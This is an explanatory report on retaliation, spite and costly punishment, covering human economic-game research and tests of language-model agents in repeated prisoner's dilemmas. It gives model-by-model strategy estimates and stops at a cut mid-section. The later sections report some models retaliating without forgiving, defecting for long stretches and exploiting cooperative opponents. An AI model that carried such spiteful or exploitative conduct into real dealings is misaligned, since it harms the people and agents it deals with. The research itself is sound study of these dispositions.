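# Retaliation, Spite and Punishment in Language-Model Agents

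## What people do when wronged, and the games that measure it

Retaliation means harming someone, or withdrawing cooperation from them, because of something they did. Examples include a shopkeeper who bars a thief, a state that answers a tariff with a tariff, and a divorcing spouse who spends the savings so that the other gets nothing. Economists, psychologists and biologists have studied retaliation in people for decades, often by having strangers play small games on computers and paying them according to their moves. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now negotiate prices, send email and work alongside other programs, and some of the parties they deal with cheat or threaten them. Researchers test the models with much the same games they once gave to students, so they can compare the models' behavior with people's.

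A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next fragment. In pretraining, developers adjust the numbers until the network predicts the next fragment well across an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, that includes feuds, war histories, revenge plays and a good deal of game theory. In post-training, they turn the predictor into an assistant with a set character by having it imitate example answers and by rewarding the answers that graders prefer. The model becomes an agent when someone connects it to a program that carries out what it writes (a game move, a message, a computer command), feeds back the result and prompts it for the next step.

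### One wrong and four answers

Suppose two traders agree to exchange goods that each values less than the other does. One ships, but the other keeps the goods and sends nothing. The injured trader can respond in at least four ways, three of which can look identical to an observer.

A trader who has been cheated may sink the cheat's next consignment, at some expense to herself, for different reasons. If she does it to discourage him and anyone watching from cheating in future, it is deterrence. If she does it because he deserves to lose it, it is vengefulness. If she does it because she enjoys other people's losses and the broken deal gave her an occasion, it is spite in its general form. She may instead ship to him again and see what happens, which is forgiveness.

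We can tell these motives apart by what a cheated trader would do if nobody could ever find out. Suppose she can pay to have the cheat's cargo sunk, and he would blame the weather and no one else would hear of it. A trader who wants only to deter keeps her money, because a secret punishment deters nobody. A vengeful trader pays, but only to hurt the man who cheated her. A spiteful trader also pays, and would as readily sink the cargo of someone who had kept every promise. A forgiving trader lets the matter drop whether or not anyone would know, while one who forgives only for her reputation would sink the cargo if she could do it secretly.

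This division follows *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a report from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving advanced AI. The report defines an agent as spiteful if it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself, at least under some conditions. Vengefulness is spite triggered by a perceived wrong, and hostility towards a particular set of people is another form of spite. The report distinguishes all of these from punishment that an agent chooses for its useful effects.

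A secret punishment can prevent later harm by disabling its target, even if it teaches no lesson, so the secrecy test does not always expose vengefulness. A cheat who has lost his only ship cannot cheat by sea again, whoever he thinks sank it. The test therefore needs a punishment too small to disable its target, such as a modest fine in a laboratory game rather than the deletion of a rival's files.

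Costly punishment is giving up some of one's own payoff to lower the payoff of someone who broke a norm. It is called second-party punishment when the victim does it and third-party punishment when an uninvolved onlooker does. Antisocial punishment is giving up payoff to harm people who cooperated. Neither these terms nor "retaliation" implies a motive.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma and its strategies

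In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The usual payoffs, with the row player's points first, are these:

| | Other player: C | Other player: D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A selfish player therefore has no reason to cooperate if the game is played only once.

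Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, and the other player follows GRIM, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects in every later round. Steady cooperation against GRIM earns 3/(1−δ) points on average. Defecting now earns 5 points in this round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperation does at least as well when δ is 1/2 or more. The prospect of retaliation can therefore sustain cooperation between two players who care only about their own points and have no desire for revenge.

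GRIM belongs to a family of conditional strategies. Each has a first move and a probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round: p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD, with the player's own move written first. The five below all start by cooperating (C).

| Strategy | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Copies the other side's last move |
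| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | Tit-for-tat, but overlooks one defection in three |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Cooperates if both sides made the same move last round |
| GRIM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never cooperates again after a defection |
| Forgiver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Retaliates once, then offers cooperation again |

The one-third in the second row comes from the payoffs. If a player overlooks a share g of defections, an opponent who always defects averages 5g + (1−g), or 1 + 4g, per round. That is no more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation as long as g is at most 1/2. An opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating is harder to deter. He earns 5 in the round when he defects and an average of 3g in the next, so he averages (5 + 3g)/2 per round, which exceeds 3 once g passes 1/3. A player can therefore overlook at most one third of defections before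 alternating earns more than cooperating.

The strategies differ most in how they recover from an accidental defection. Suppose both players use the same strategy and one plays D by mistake instead of C. Two GRIM players never cooperate again and drop from 3 points a round to 1. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting on each other and average 2.5 until another mistake breaks the pattern. Under generous tit-for-tat, the player who was just defected on has a one-in-three chance of cooperating anyway, which ends the cycle. Win-stay lose-shift recovers fastest, since both players defect once and then return to C, but a player who always defects can exploit it every second round. Forgiver returns to cooperation immediately after mutual defection, but after a single mistake two Forgiver players alternate defections as tit-for-tat players do, provided they move simultaneously.

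The game is seriously limited as a test for revenge, because a player who retaliates by answering D with D also earns 1 point instead of 0. A player with no desire for revenge would do the same. To find out whether anyone would retaliate at a loss, an experimenter has to use a game in which hurting a wrongdoer lowers the player's own score.

### Three games that put a price on punishment

The ultimatum game is the simplest way to measure what people do when wronged. One player receives a sum, say $10, and proposes how to split it with a second player. If the second player accepts, both take their shares. If the second player rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who rejects an offer of $2 therefore gives up $2 to deny the proposer $8.

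In the public-goods game, players decide how many of their tokens to put into a common project. In the version that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) adapted for use around the world in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, four players start with 20 tokens each, and every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, whether or not they contributed. Contributing a token therefore costs a player 0.6 tokens. Each player ends with 32 tokens if everybody contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. One free-rider among three full contributors ends with 44, while the others get 24. In the punishment version, players then see what each has contributed and can spend tokens to reduce one another's earnings, with each token spent removing 3. The free-rider gained 12 tokens by not contributing, so the other three players can cancel the gain by spending four tokens between them.

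The third-party punishment game adds an onlooker. One player holds 100 points and may give some to a second player, who has none. A third player, who has 50 points, watches and can give up points to take three times as many from the first. The first player's choice doesn't affect the onlooker's points, and punishing earns him none. In the original experiment, almost two-thirds of onlookers punished stingy splits.

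### How people answer defection

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the best-known contest of strategies, which he described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited game theorists to submit programs for a 200-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, received 14 entries, and played every program against every other. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504 points. Two programs that cooperated in every round would each have scored 600. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. He received 62, and tit-for-tat won again. In the first tournament, the lowest-scoring program among those that never defected first was one that never forgave a defection, the same strategy as GRIM.

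Later writers have often drawn too much from Axelrod's tournaments, which tested programs that people designed at leisure, not how people react when provoked. A program's ranking also depended on the other entrants. Axelrod pointed out that a more lenient program, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. When someone entered it in the second, it finished well down the list.

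People do punish in laboratory games, but it does not seem to benefit them. In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 students from the Boston area play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a 0.75 chance of another round each time. In the control sessions, players could cooperate (lose 1 so that the other player gained 2 or 3, depending on the session) or defect (gain 1 while the other player lost 1). In the treatment sessions, they could also punish, losing 1 to take 4 from the other player. This option raised cooperation from 21.2% to 52.4% of moves where cooperating gave the other player 2, and from 43.0% to 59.7% where it gave 3.

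Average earnings did not change significantly in either case, because the cost of the punishments offset the gains from extra cooperation. Players punished in only 7.6% and 5.8% of decisions, but those who punished most tended to earn the least, and in one treatment the five top earners never punished. In some games, for example, one player punished a defection, the other punished back, and both lost heavily for the rest of the encounter.

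This correlation could arise if punishers happened to meet more defectors, so Dreber and colleagues looked only at what players did straight after a defection. High earners responded by defecting, and low earners responded by punishing, which fits the view that the choice of response affected earnings. However, the encounters lasted at most nine rounds, and the researchers accept that punishment might raise average earnings in longer games or with other payoffs.

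People are far more patient with a defection that might be an accident. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 participants at Harvard play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 7/8 chance of another round. In the main treatments, the computer flipped each intended move to its opposite with probability 1/8. Players knew when their own move had been flipped but not when the other player's had, so any defection they saw might have been accidental. The benefit of cooperation ranged from 1.5 to 4 times its cost. People cooperated in 32% of rounds at the lowest ratio, where no pair of selfish players could sustain cooperation, and in 49 to 61% at the higher ratios.

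Two measures from this experiment are especially useful for comparison with machines. Leniency means continuing to cooperate after the partner's first defection. With noise, when a defection could be an accident, people did this in 63 to 77% of cases in the treatments that could support cooperation, compared with 13 to 42% in similar games without noise. Forgiveness was measured as cooperating again in the round after cooperation had broken down, which people did in 18 to 33% of cases with noise and 6 to 28% without. People were therefore much more lenient when there was noise, but only somewhat more forgiving.

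To find out which strategies produced these figures, Fudenberg and colleagues listed twenty candidates, assumed that each participant followed one of them with occasional mistakes, and estimated the mixture that best fitted the choices. Few participants played plain tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift. The most common cooperative strategies either waited for two defections before punishing once or twice, or were lenient versions of GRIM that stopped cooperating for good after two or three defections. No strategy accounted for more than 30% of players in any treatment, and in every treatment a substantial group seemed to defect throughout. Lenient players said they gave a partner the benefit of the doubt the first time. Their behaviour in a separate game of giving money away suggested that they were patient for strategic reasons rather than out of kindness.

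The finding appears solid. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists one replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in its replication atlas, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and records it as successful. The estimates of which strategies people use are less settled. Dal Bó and Fréchette, working without noise, could explain most of their data with tit-for-tat and constant defection. Part of the difficulty is that many strategies lead to the same choices until someone defects. If two players cooperate in every round, the data don't show how either would have responded to a defection. Noise complicates the game for the players, but it helps the experimenter because it causes defections that players must respond to.

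### How much people pay to punish

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first ultimatum experiment and published it in 1982 as *An Experimental Analysis of Ultimatum Bargaining*. A purely selfish responder should take any positive sum, and a proposer who expects that should offer almost nothing. Their proposers rarely offered that little, and some responders refused real money. In later experiments in rich countries, proposers typically offered 40 to 50% of the sum, and responders refused offers below 20% about half the time.

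The pattern varies across cultures. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies and reported mean offers from 26% to 58% of the sum. Researchers who later ran field games in fifteen populations, including a version in which an onlooker could punish, found some willingness to pay to punish in every population. The amount varied a great deal, and populations that punished more also gave more away. In some places people refuse unusually generous offers, which Herrmann and colleagues read as possible suspicion of a stranger who seems too kind. Young children also refuse splits that favour them, according to the psychologist David Marcus in Washington State University's *Spite raised to a new scale*.

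An ultimatum rejection is hard to interpret because the same refusal could come from anger at the proposer, a dislike of unequal splits no matter who makes them, or pleasure in the proposer's loss.

Public-goods games show more clearly who punishes whom. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gachter found that cooperators were widely willing to pay to punish free-riders, even when they had nothing material to gain. They later reshuffled the groups after every round, so that no one met the same person twice. Contributions still fell over six rounds without punishment and rose over six rounds with it. Because punishers never met the same free-rider again, only strangers benefited if the free-rider reformed, and Fehr and Gachter called the punishment altruistic. They traced it to anger at the free-riders.

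That optimistic picture depends on where the experiments took place. Herrmann and colleagues ran the same game, ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with 1,120 students in sixteen cities. In every city, people punished those who gave less than they did, and by roughly similar amounts. The cities differed in antisocial punishment, which is paying to hurt a player who gave as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham but common in Muscat and Athens, and in some cities people punished generous contributors as heavily as free-riders.

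With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29% of the endowment in the least cooperative city to 90% in the most cooperative. Across the sixteen cities, contributions were lower where antisocial punishment was heavier (rank correlation −0.90). Punishment raised cooperation in eleven cities, though in some of them the increase was only weakly significant, and made no significant difference in the other five. Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries with a weak rule of law and a tolerant attitude to tax evasion and fare-dodging. These national differences can suggest an explanation but hardly prove one, because the study compared only sixteen student groups and countries differ in many other ways.

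Herrmann and colleagues favour revenge as the explanation for the punishment of cooperators in most of the cities. Players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round spent more on punishing cooperators in the next. They were not told who had punished them, but high contributors were the likely suspects. When each city was tested separately, the effect was significant in seven, weakly significant in two, positive but not significant in six and slightly negative in one. The researchers also allow for other motives, including a taste for dominance, a wish to come out ahead of the others, and resentment of people whose generosity makes one look bad.

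### Harm without a wrong

Some people will hurt others who have done nothing to them. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009), Abbink and Sadrieh gave two players money and let each destroy some of the other's for no material gain. Players seldom did so when the victim could tell who was responsible, but destruction became much more common when a random process might also have destroyed the money, so the victim couldn't be sure.

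Secrecy therefore gives someone who punishes to deter less reason to act, because the target will never know, but it also gives someone who destroys for pleasure less to fear. An experimenter who compares open and hidden harm can learn about people's motives from whether harm rises or falls, as well as from how much it changes.

Psychologists have also tried to measure spite as a personality trait. Marcus and his colleagues built a scale that asks people how far they agree with 17 statements, and more than 1,200 people filled it in. Washington State University reports that people high in psychopathy scored highest, narcissists and manipulative people also scored higher, men scored higher than women, and older people scored lower. One statement is about turning up loud music after a neighbour complains, at the risk of a fine. Another is about preferring that nobody in a class get extra credit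 if others would get more. Only the first describes a response to something another person did, so the scale mixes retaliation with general spite, and a high score does not show which of them a person is prone to.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, unconditional, general spite seems rare in people. Hostility towards outsiders is much more common, and the Center points to its role in genocides and war crimes.

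### Why people take revenge

The evidence so far doesn't show why people punish. A player who punishes a free-rider he will never meet again might still hope to reform him for the benefit of others, and might succeed. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) describes an experiment designed to rule out that motive. The experiment comes closer than any other work here to the secrecy test described above.

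Their game, played in Zurich, had three players. A punisher and a bystander each entrusted 5 Swiss francs to a third person, the trustee, and the experimenters multiplied the money by a number between 2 and 6. The trustee then sent back nothing, 25% or 50% to one of the two, while a computer decided what the other received. The punisher then got another 5 francs and could spend any part of it to cut the trustee's earnings, and each 0.10 franc spent removed 0.20. This was second-party punishment when the trustee's choice affected the punisher, and third-party punishment when it affected the bystander.

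Half the time the trustee received a note about the punishment. Otherwise he was not told and could not work it out, because he did not know how much money he had started with or what the computer had sent back. The punishers knew this and had to pass a quiz on it. In other games the computer made both decisions about repayment, so the trustee was not to blame. Each of the 111 punishers played 54 games with different partners, and one game, drawn at random, counted for real money.

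The design separates the motives because each predicts a different pattern:

| Motive | Trustee will learn of it | Trustee will never learn of it | Computer chose the repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Punishes unfairness | No extra punishment for unfairness | No extra punishment for unfairness |
| Vengefulness | Punishes unfairness | Punishes unfairness | No extra punishment for unfairness |
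| Spite or dislike of inequality | Punishes low repayment | Punishes low repayment | Punishes low repayment |

Even when the trustee would not find out, victims were more likely to punish an unfair trustee than a fair one, and they spent more on it. The standardised effect sizes were 0.61 and 0.74 (0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large), compared with about 1.0 for both when the trustee would know. Onlookers showed the same pattern more weakly, and the result for how much they spent fell just short of the usual significance threshold. Punishment was also heavier when the trustee, rather than the computer, had chosen the low repayment, so inequality and general spite cannot fully explain it. Victims and onlookers both punished more often and more heavily when the trustee would find out, so deterrence also played a part.

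Being the victim rather than an onlooker strengthened the wish to hurt the trustee, but not the wish to let him know about it. There was also a little punishment of trustees who had repaid the full 50%. It did not depend on whether they would find out, which suggests that those punishers wanted to do damage rather than send a message.

People's stated motives only partly predicted how they punished. On a five-point scale, they rated deterrence at 3.06 and retribution at 1.75. Their deterrence ratings correlated with how much more they spent when the trustee would know (0.42), but their retribution ratings did not correlate with their hidden punishment (0.02). Crockett and colleagues suggest that people either lack insight into the wish to hurt or prefer not to admit it. The punishers were all young men in one city, which limits how well the exact figures generalize.

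Jackson, Choi and Gelfand reviewed a wider literature in *Revenge: A Multilevel Review and Synthesis* (2019), which the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes at length, and similarly concluded that deterrence may be among the weakest of the immediate causes of revenge. People cite deterrence when asked to justify revenge, but when they decide how severe a punishment should be, they attend much more to whether it matches the offence than to whether it would prevent another. Vengeful people also often feel less safe than others, which is odd if they take revenge for protection. The reviewers add that people punish partners they will not meet again. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Crockett and colleagues point out, a person who knows he was punished in a laboratory may behave better outside it. Hidden punishment avoids this problem because the person punished doesn't know about it.

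Revenge may not bring the satisfaction people expect. In *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (2008), Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert let some participants, but not others, punish a free-rider in a group game. People predicted that punishing would make them feel better, but those who punished felt worse than those who could not, apparently because they kept thinking about the offender.

Revenge may still exist because it deters. McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak argue in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (2013) that natural selection shaped the desire for revenge because, over many generations, people who hit back suffered fewer attacks. Others learned that harming them had consequences and gave their interests more weight. In this account, forgiveness evolved alongside revenge to preserve relationships whose remaining value outweighed the injury. On this view, people need not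 calculate whether revenge will deter. Anger moves them to retaliate, much as hunger gets people to eat without any thought of nutrition.

If that is right, the desire should misfire in settings unlike those that shaped it. Secretly punishing a stranger in a laboratory seems to be an example. The Center on Long-Term Risk interprets the disproportion of much human revenge the same way, but allows that revenge may have had other origins. Being known to want revenge can also make someone's threats credible, which matters a good deal for how an agent ought to behave.

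### Whether onlookers punish outside the laboratory

Onlookers in laboratory games pay to punish wrongdoers, but critics doubt that such third-party punishment is common in ordinary life. Baumard (2010), in *Has Punishment Played a Role in the Evolution of Cooperation?*, reviewed the anthropological record and argued that hunter-gatherers rarely punish cheats, and instead avoid them and find other partners. He interprets the punishment in economic games as a response to an artificial situation in which players cannot walk away.

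*The 'Spiteful' Origins of Human Cooperation* (Marlowe et al., 2011) reports experiments across many societies. People in small societies punished those who had wronged them about as readily as people elsewhere did, but they rarely punished on behalf of others. Punishment by onlookers was mostly confined to large, complex societies. The researchers concluded that anger at one's own injuries is the more universal response.

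The laboratory evidence also depends on design. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) reported that participants gave up money 74% of the time to penalise someone who had split a sum unevenly, but doing so also rewarded a fair player. When Turillo and colleagues (2002) separated the two, 15% of participants punished unfair players, about as many as punished fair ones. People also punish more when others are watching. Crockett and colleagues avoid some of these problems by testing victims and onlookers in one three-player game. They still find hidden punishment by onlookers, but it is their weakest effect. On balance, the evidence that victims retaliate is strong both inside and outside the laboratory, but the evidence that strangers routinely pay to punish on their behalf is strong only for the games, so a baseline for onlookers is less certain.

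### Human yardsticks

A model's behaviour in these games means little without human results from the same version of the game to compare it with.

| Behaviour | Human figure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates straight after a partner's first defection | 13–42% without noise; 63–77% with noise | Repeated prisoner's dilemma; noise flips 1 move in 8 (Fudenberg and colleagues) |
| Returns to cooperation after a breakdown | 6–28% without noise; 18–33% with noise | The same games |
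| Chooses costly punishment when C and D are also available | 5.8–7.6% of moves | Pay 1 to remove 4; chance of another round 0.75 (Dreber and colleagues) |
| Contributes when others can punish | 29–90% of endowment, by city | Four players, ten rounds; pay 1 to remove 3 (Herrmann and colleagues) |
| Rejects an ultimatum offer below 20% | About half | One-shot games in rich countries |
| Punishes unfairness more than fairness in secret | Effect size 0.61 (how often), 0.74 (how much) | Victims only; pay 0.10 to remove 0.20 (Crockett and colleagues) |

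Noise alone, meaning a chance that a player's move is changed by error, raises the share of people who don't retaliate at once from a minority to a clear majority. A model that retaliates at once in 60% of cases would look ordinary compared with people in a noiseless game and harsh compared with people who know that errors can happen. A tester has to decide whether errors can happen and state this in the instructions.

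Each point spent on punishment removes 2 to 4 points, depending on the row, and the players' choices also differ. In the experiment by Dreber and colleagues, a player who punished gave up the chance to cooperate or defect in that round, whereas in the public-goods game punishment came as a separate step afterwards. Punishment rates from the two designs are therefore not directly comparable.

Most of the participants were students, and the city-by-city results show how much the choice of students matters. An agent that punished generous contributors would be far outside the range for Boston but well inside it for Muscat. People also punish in secret, so the human level in the last row is above zero, but few would want an agent that matches it.

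## Testing how an agent answers defection in repeated games

Comparing a model with the human figures above requires similar measurements from the model, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma is the easiest test to start with. A tester describes the rules in text, has the other player defect, and records what the model does next. Researchers have done this with language models since 2023, and their results vary widely. Some of the variation comes from real differences between models, but much of it comes from the set-up, since adding one sentence to the prompt can change how a model plays.

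### Setting up the game

The first step is to set the payoffs, and most researchers keep the values of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from Axelrod's tournaments. A tester who changes them should check that defecting still earns more whatever the other player does, and that mutual cooperation still earns more than taking turns exploiting each other. With the standard values, each player earns 6 points from two rounds of mutual cooperation and 5 from taking turns.

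The two moves need neutral names, such as F and J or L and R. "Cooperate" and "defect" signal which move is the nice one and evoke textbook discussions of the game. A model may favour one letter or whichever option comes first, so it is worth swapping the letters and the order between runs.

The tester then decides what to tell the agent about the length of the game. If everyone knows that it lasts ten rounds, a selfish player has a reason to defect in round ten, when nobody can retaliate. The player then has a reason to defect in round nine, because both players will defect in round ten anyway, and so on back to the start. Defection in such a game may have nothing to do with how the other player behaved. The tester can avoid this by giving a probability that the game continues after each round, if that probability is at least the 1/2 that cooperation needs. The instructions should also state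 whether a move can go wrong by accident.

The opponent should be a script that cooperates for a few rounds, defects once and then cooperates for the rest of the game. Two other scripts serve as controls. One always cooperates, which shows how often the model defects without provocation, and the other always defects, which shows whether the model protects itself. Having models play one another rarely works as a test. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, had five models play each other and themselves for ten rounds, once knowing when the game would end and once not knowing. In these 30 games, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round of each game whose ending it knew, so no model had a chance to respond to a defection.

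The number of runs matters because models answer partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much, and setting it to 0 removes most but not all of the randomness. If a model cooperates in none of 50 runs, its true cooperation rate could be as high as 7%, using the usual 95% interval. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 380 runs, with no cooperation in any of them.

Finally, the tester records the model version, date, settings, full prompt, every move by both players and any reasons the model gives. The four conditional probabilities are calculated from the moves. Retaliation is measured by the gap between p_CC and p_CD, which is how much less often the model cooperates after the other player defects on it than after mutual cooperation. A model with both at zero always defects, which isn't retaliation. p_DC and p_DD show whether and how the model returns to cooperation.

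### Playing the game or asking about every case

One of the two ways to get these probabilities is to play the whole game against a script, showing the model the record of moves so far each round. This is closer to what an agent would meet in use, and it can reveal a grudge that builds up over several rounds. But some situations, such as mutual defection, may rarely come up.

The alternative, which Pal and colleagues used for their main experiment, is to ask for moves without playing the game. They told the model what both players had supposedly done in the previous round, asked for its next move, and repeated this for each of the four possible outcomes. Every outcome gets the same number of answers, and together the answers give a complete strategy whose results against any opponent can be calculated. However, the history is invented, so the model may read that it defected in a round it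 never played. It also sees only one round, so it can't respond to anything the other player did earlier.

The amount of history a model sees can change how it responds to the same defection. When Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, saw only that it had cooperated and the other player had defected, it then cooperated in 13 of 50 trials. When the prompt added that both had cooperated in the round before, it cooperated in 38 of 50. When the prompt presented the defection as the opening round of the game, it cooperated in 3 of 50. Testers who report a model's forgiveness rate should therefore say how much of the history the model could see.

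### The first tests, on GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, played scripts against OpenAI's GPT-4 and two older models. The game lasted ten rounds, with options named F and J and the temperature set to 0. When one script defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Changing the order of the options, their names, or the currency from points to dollars or coins did not change this.

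Akata and colleagues called GPT-4 unforgiving, but their follow-up test can be read another way. They told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, and it defected in every round, which earned it the most points. That looks more like exploiting a cooperative player than refusing to forgive a defection. GPT-4 also knew when the game would end, which gave it a further reason to defect. When the researchers told it instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating in round 3.

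Some other models of that generation retaliated too little. In *Nicer than Humans* (2025), Fontana, Pierri and Aiello had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against an opponent that cooperated with a fixed probability, repeating each setting 100 times. According to Pal and colleagues' review of earlier work, Llama 3 behaved much like GRIM, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 failed to retaliate even when the opponent cooperated less than 30% of the time. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 began cooperating unconditionally after round 50, which is about the worst possible response.

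### Tournaments between developers' models

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in seven Axelrod-style tournaments. In six of them, the players were two copies each of ten scripted strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. Every player met every other in each of five phases, and strategies that scored above average gained copies in the next phase while weak ones lost them. The players in the seventh tournament were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a random player and a script that tried to infer its opponent's strategy.

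The prompts gave the payoffs, the record of moves so far and the chance that the game would end after each round. Changing that chance produced the clearest difference between the two developers' newer models:

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

When the game has a 75% chance of ending after each round, a selfish player should defect, because the 1/4 chance of continuing is well below the 1/2 that cooperation needs. Gemini defected, and its copies ended up with 16 of the 24 places, while GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Gemini as ruthless, and it was in this tournament, but almost none of its defection can be retaliation.

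The longer games are more informative about how agents respond to defection. Gemini 2.5 Flash occasionally defected without provocation, and its score depended on how the scripted opponent responded. Over 20 matches in the tournament with a 10% chance of ending, it averaged 37.65 points against win-stay lose-shift, which lets a player return to cooperation, and 21.90 against GRIM, which doesn't. Match lengths were random, so the exact figures partly reflect chance. In the seventh tournament, all three models cooperated in more than 92% of moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros found Claude 3 Haiku the most forgiving, willing to cooperate again both after the other side had defected on it and after it had successfully defected itself.

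The models also wrote a short reason for each move, almost 32,000 in all. In one example, Gemini justified defecting by saying that the game might end soon and that its opponent would probably defect too. Two other models coded a tenth of these texts, but only for mentions of the game's length and guesses about the opponent, so the coding can't show how often a model defected because it thought the other side deserved it.

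Each tournament ran only once, and the models were developers' small, cheap versions rather than their best ones. Pal and colleagues add that the conditional probabilities from these games average over many different histories of up to 20 moves, so they summarise how a model behaved against those opponents rather than its strategy. The labels "ruthless Gemini" and "cooperative OpenAI" are probably the least reliable part of the work.

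### Five models, decision by decision

The most detailed measurements come from a January 2026 paper by Pal and colleagues, who tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. They set the temperature to 0 where the model allowed it and GPT-5's reasoning effort to high. The prompt gave the rules in plain words, with L for cooperation and R for defection, mentioned "several rounds", and asked for one letter with no explanation. Each model made its opening move 50 times, and its next move 50 times after each of the four possible outcomes of a round.

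| Model | First move C | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD | Nearest named strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | Win-stay lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | GRIM |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.54 | 1.00 | Between Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | Generous tit-for-tat |

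Four of the five models always retaliate immediately. In games without accidents, people let a first defection pass in 13 to 42% of cases, so Llama falls within the human range and the other four are harsher than people in their immediate reply. After retaliating once, Claude goes straight back to cooperating, GPT-5 does so about half the time, and the other two hardly ever do.

Claude's strategy can also be exploited. An opponent who defects in every round gets 5 points, then 1 when Claude retaliates, then 5 again, because Claude cooperates after mutual defection. This averages 3 points per round, the same as steady cooperation. But the 5 comes first, so any chance that the game will end after a round makes constant defection better on average. With a 50% chance of ending after each round, the constant defector earns about 22% more on average than a cooperator would. Claude played the same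 way even when the prompt gave that figure.

### One defection, worked through

These figures determine how long each model would retaliate on average. Suppose both players have been cooperating, and the other player defects once and then cooperates in every later round. The model defects in response with probability 1 − p_CD. If it does, it has defected against a cooperator, so it returns to cooperation in each following round with probability p_DC. Its defection therefore lasts 1/p_DC rounds on average. Because p_CC is 1 for all five models, they keep cooperating once they return to it. The expected number of defections is (1 − p_CD)/p_DC.

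| Model | Calculation | Expected rounds of defection | If p_DC is at either end of its 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74/0.98 | 0.76 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1/1 | 1 | 1–1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 1/0.54 | 1.9 | 1.5–2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1/0.02 | 50 | 10 or more |
| GPT-4o | 1/0 | No end | 14 or more |

The figure of 50 rounds for Gemini comes from a single cooperative answer in 50 trials, and another batch could easily have contained none or three. The evidence shows that Gemini and GPT-4o would both defect for far longer than the other three models, but not which of the two would defect for longer.

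Gemini may have kept defecting to exploit a cooperator rather than out of a grudge, since defecting on a cooperator earns 5 points a round instead of 3. The prompt behind p_DC supports this reading. It describes only the last round, in which the model defected and the other player cooperated, so Gemini could not have been punishing the other player's earlier defection.

Pal and colleagues also ran a version that showed the model two rounds, which better tests whether its later defections are retaliation. In one case the model had just defected in reply to a defection. In the other it had just defected unprovoked, after mutual cooperation. The other player cooperated in the latest round of both. If the later defections were retaliation, the model should be slower to return to cooperation when it had been provoked. GPT-4o never returned in either case, Gemini did so at most three times in 50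 in either, and Llama always did. GPT-5 cooperated in 25 of 50 trials when provoked and 32 of 50 when unprovoked, a gap that chance could easily produce. So for these four models, the first defection in reply looks like retaliation, but most of the later ones look like self-interest.

### What GRIM costs when players slip

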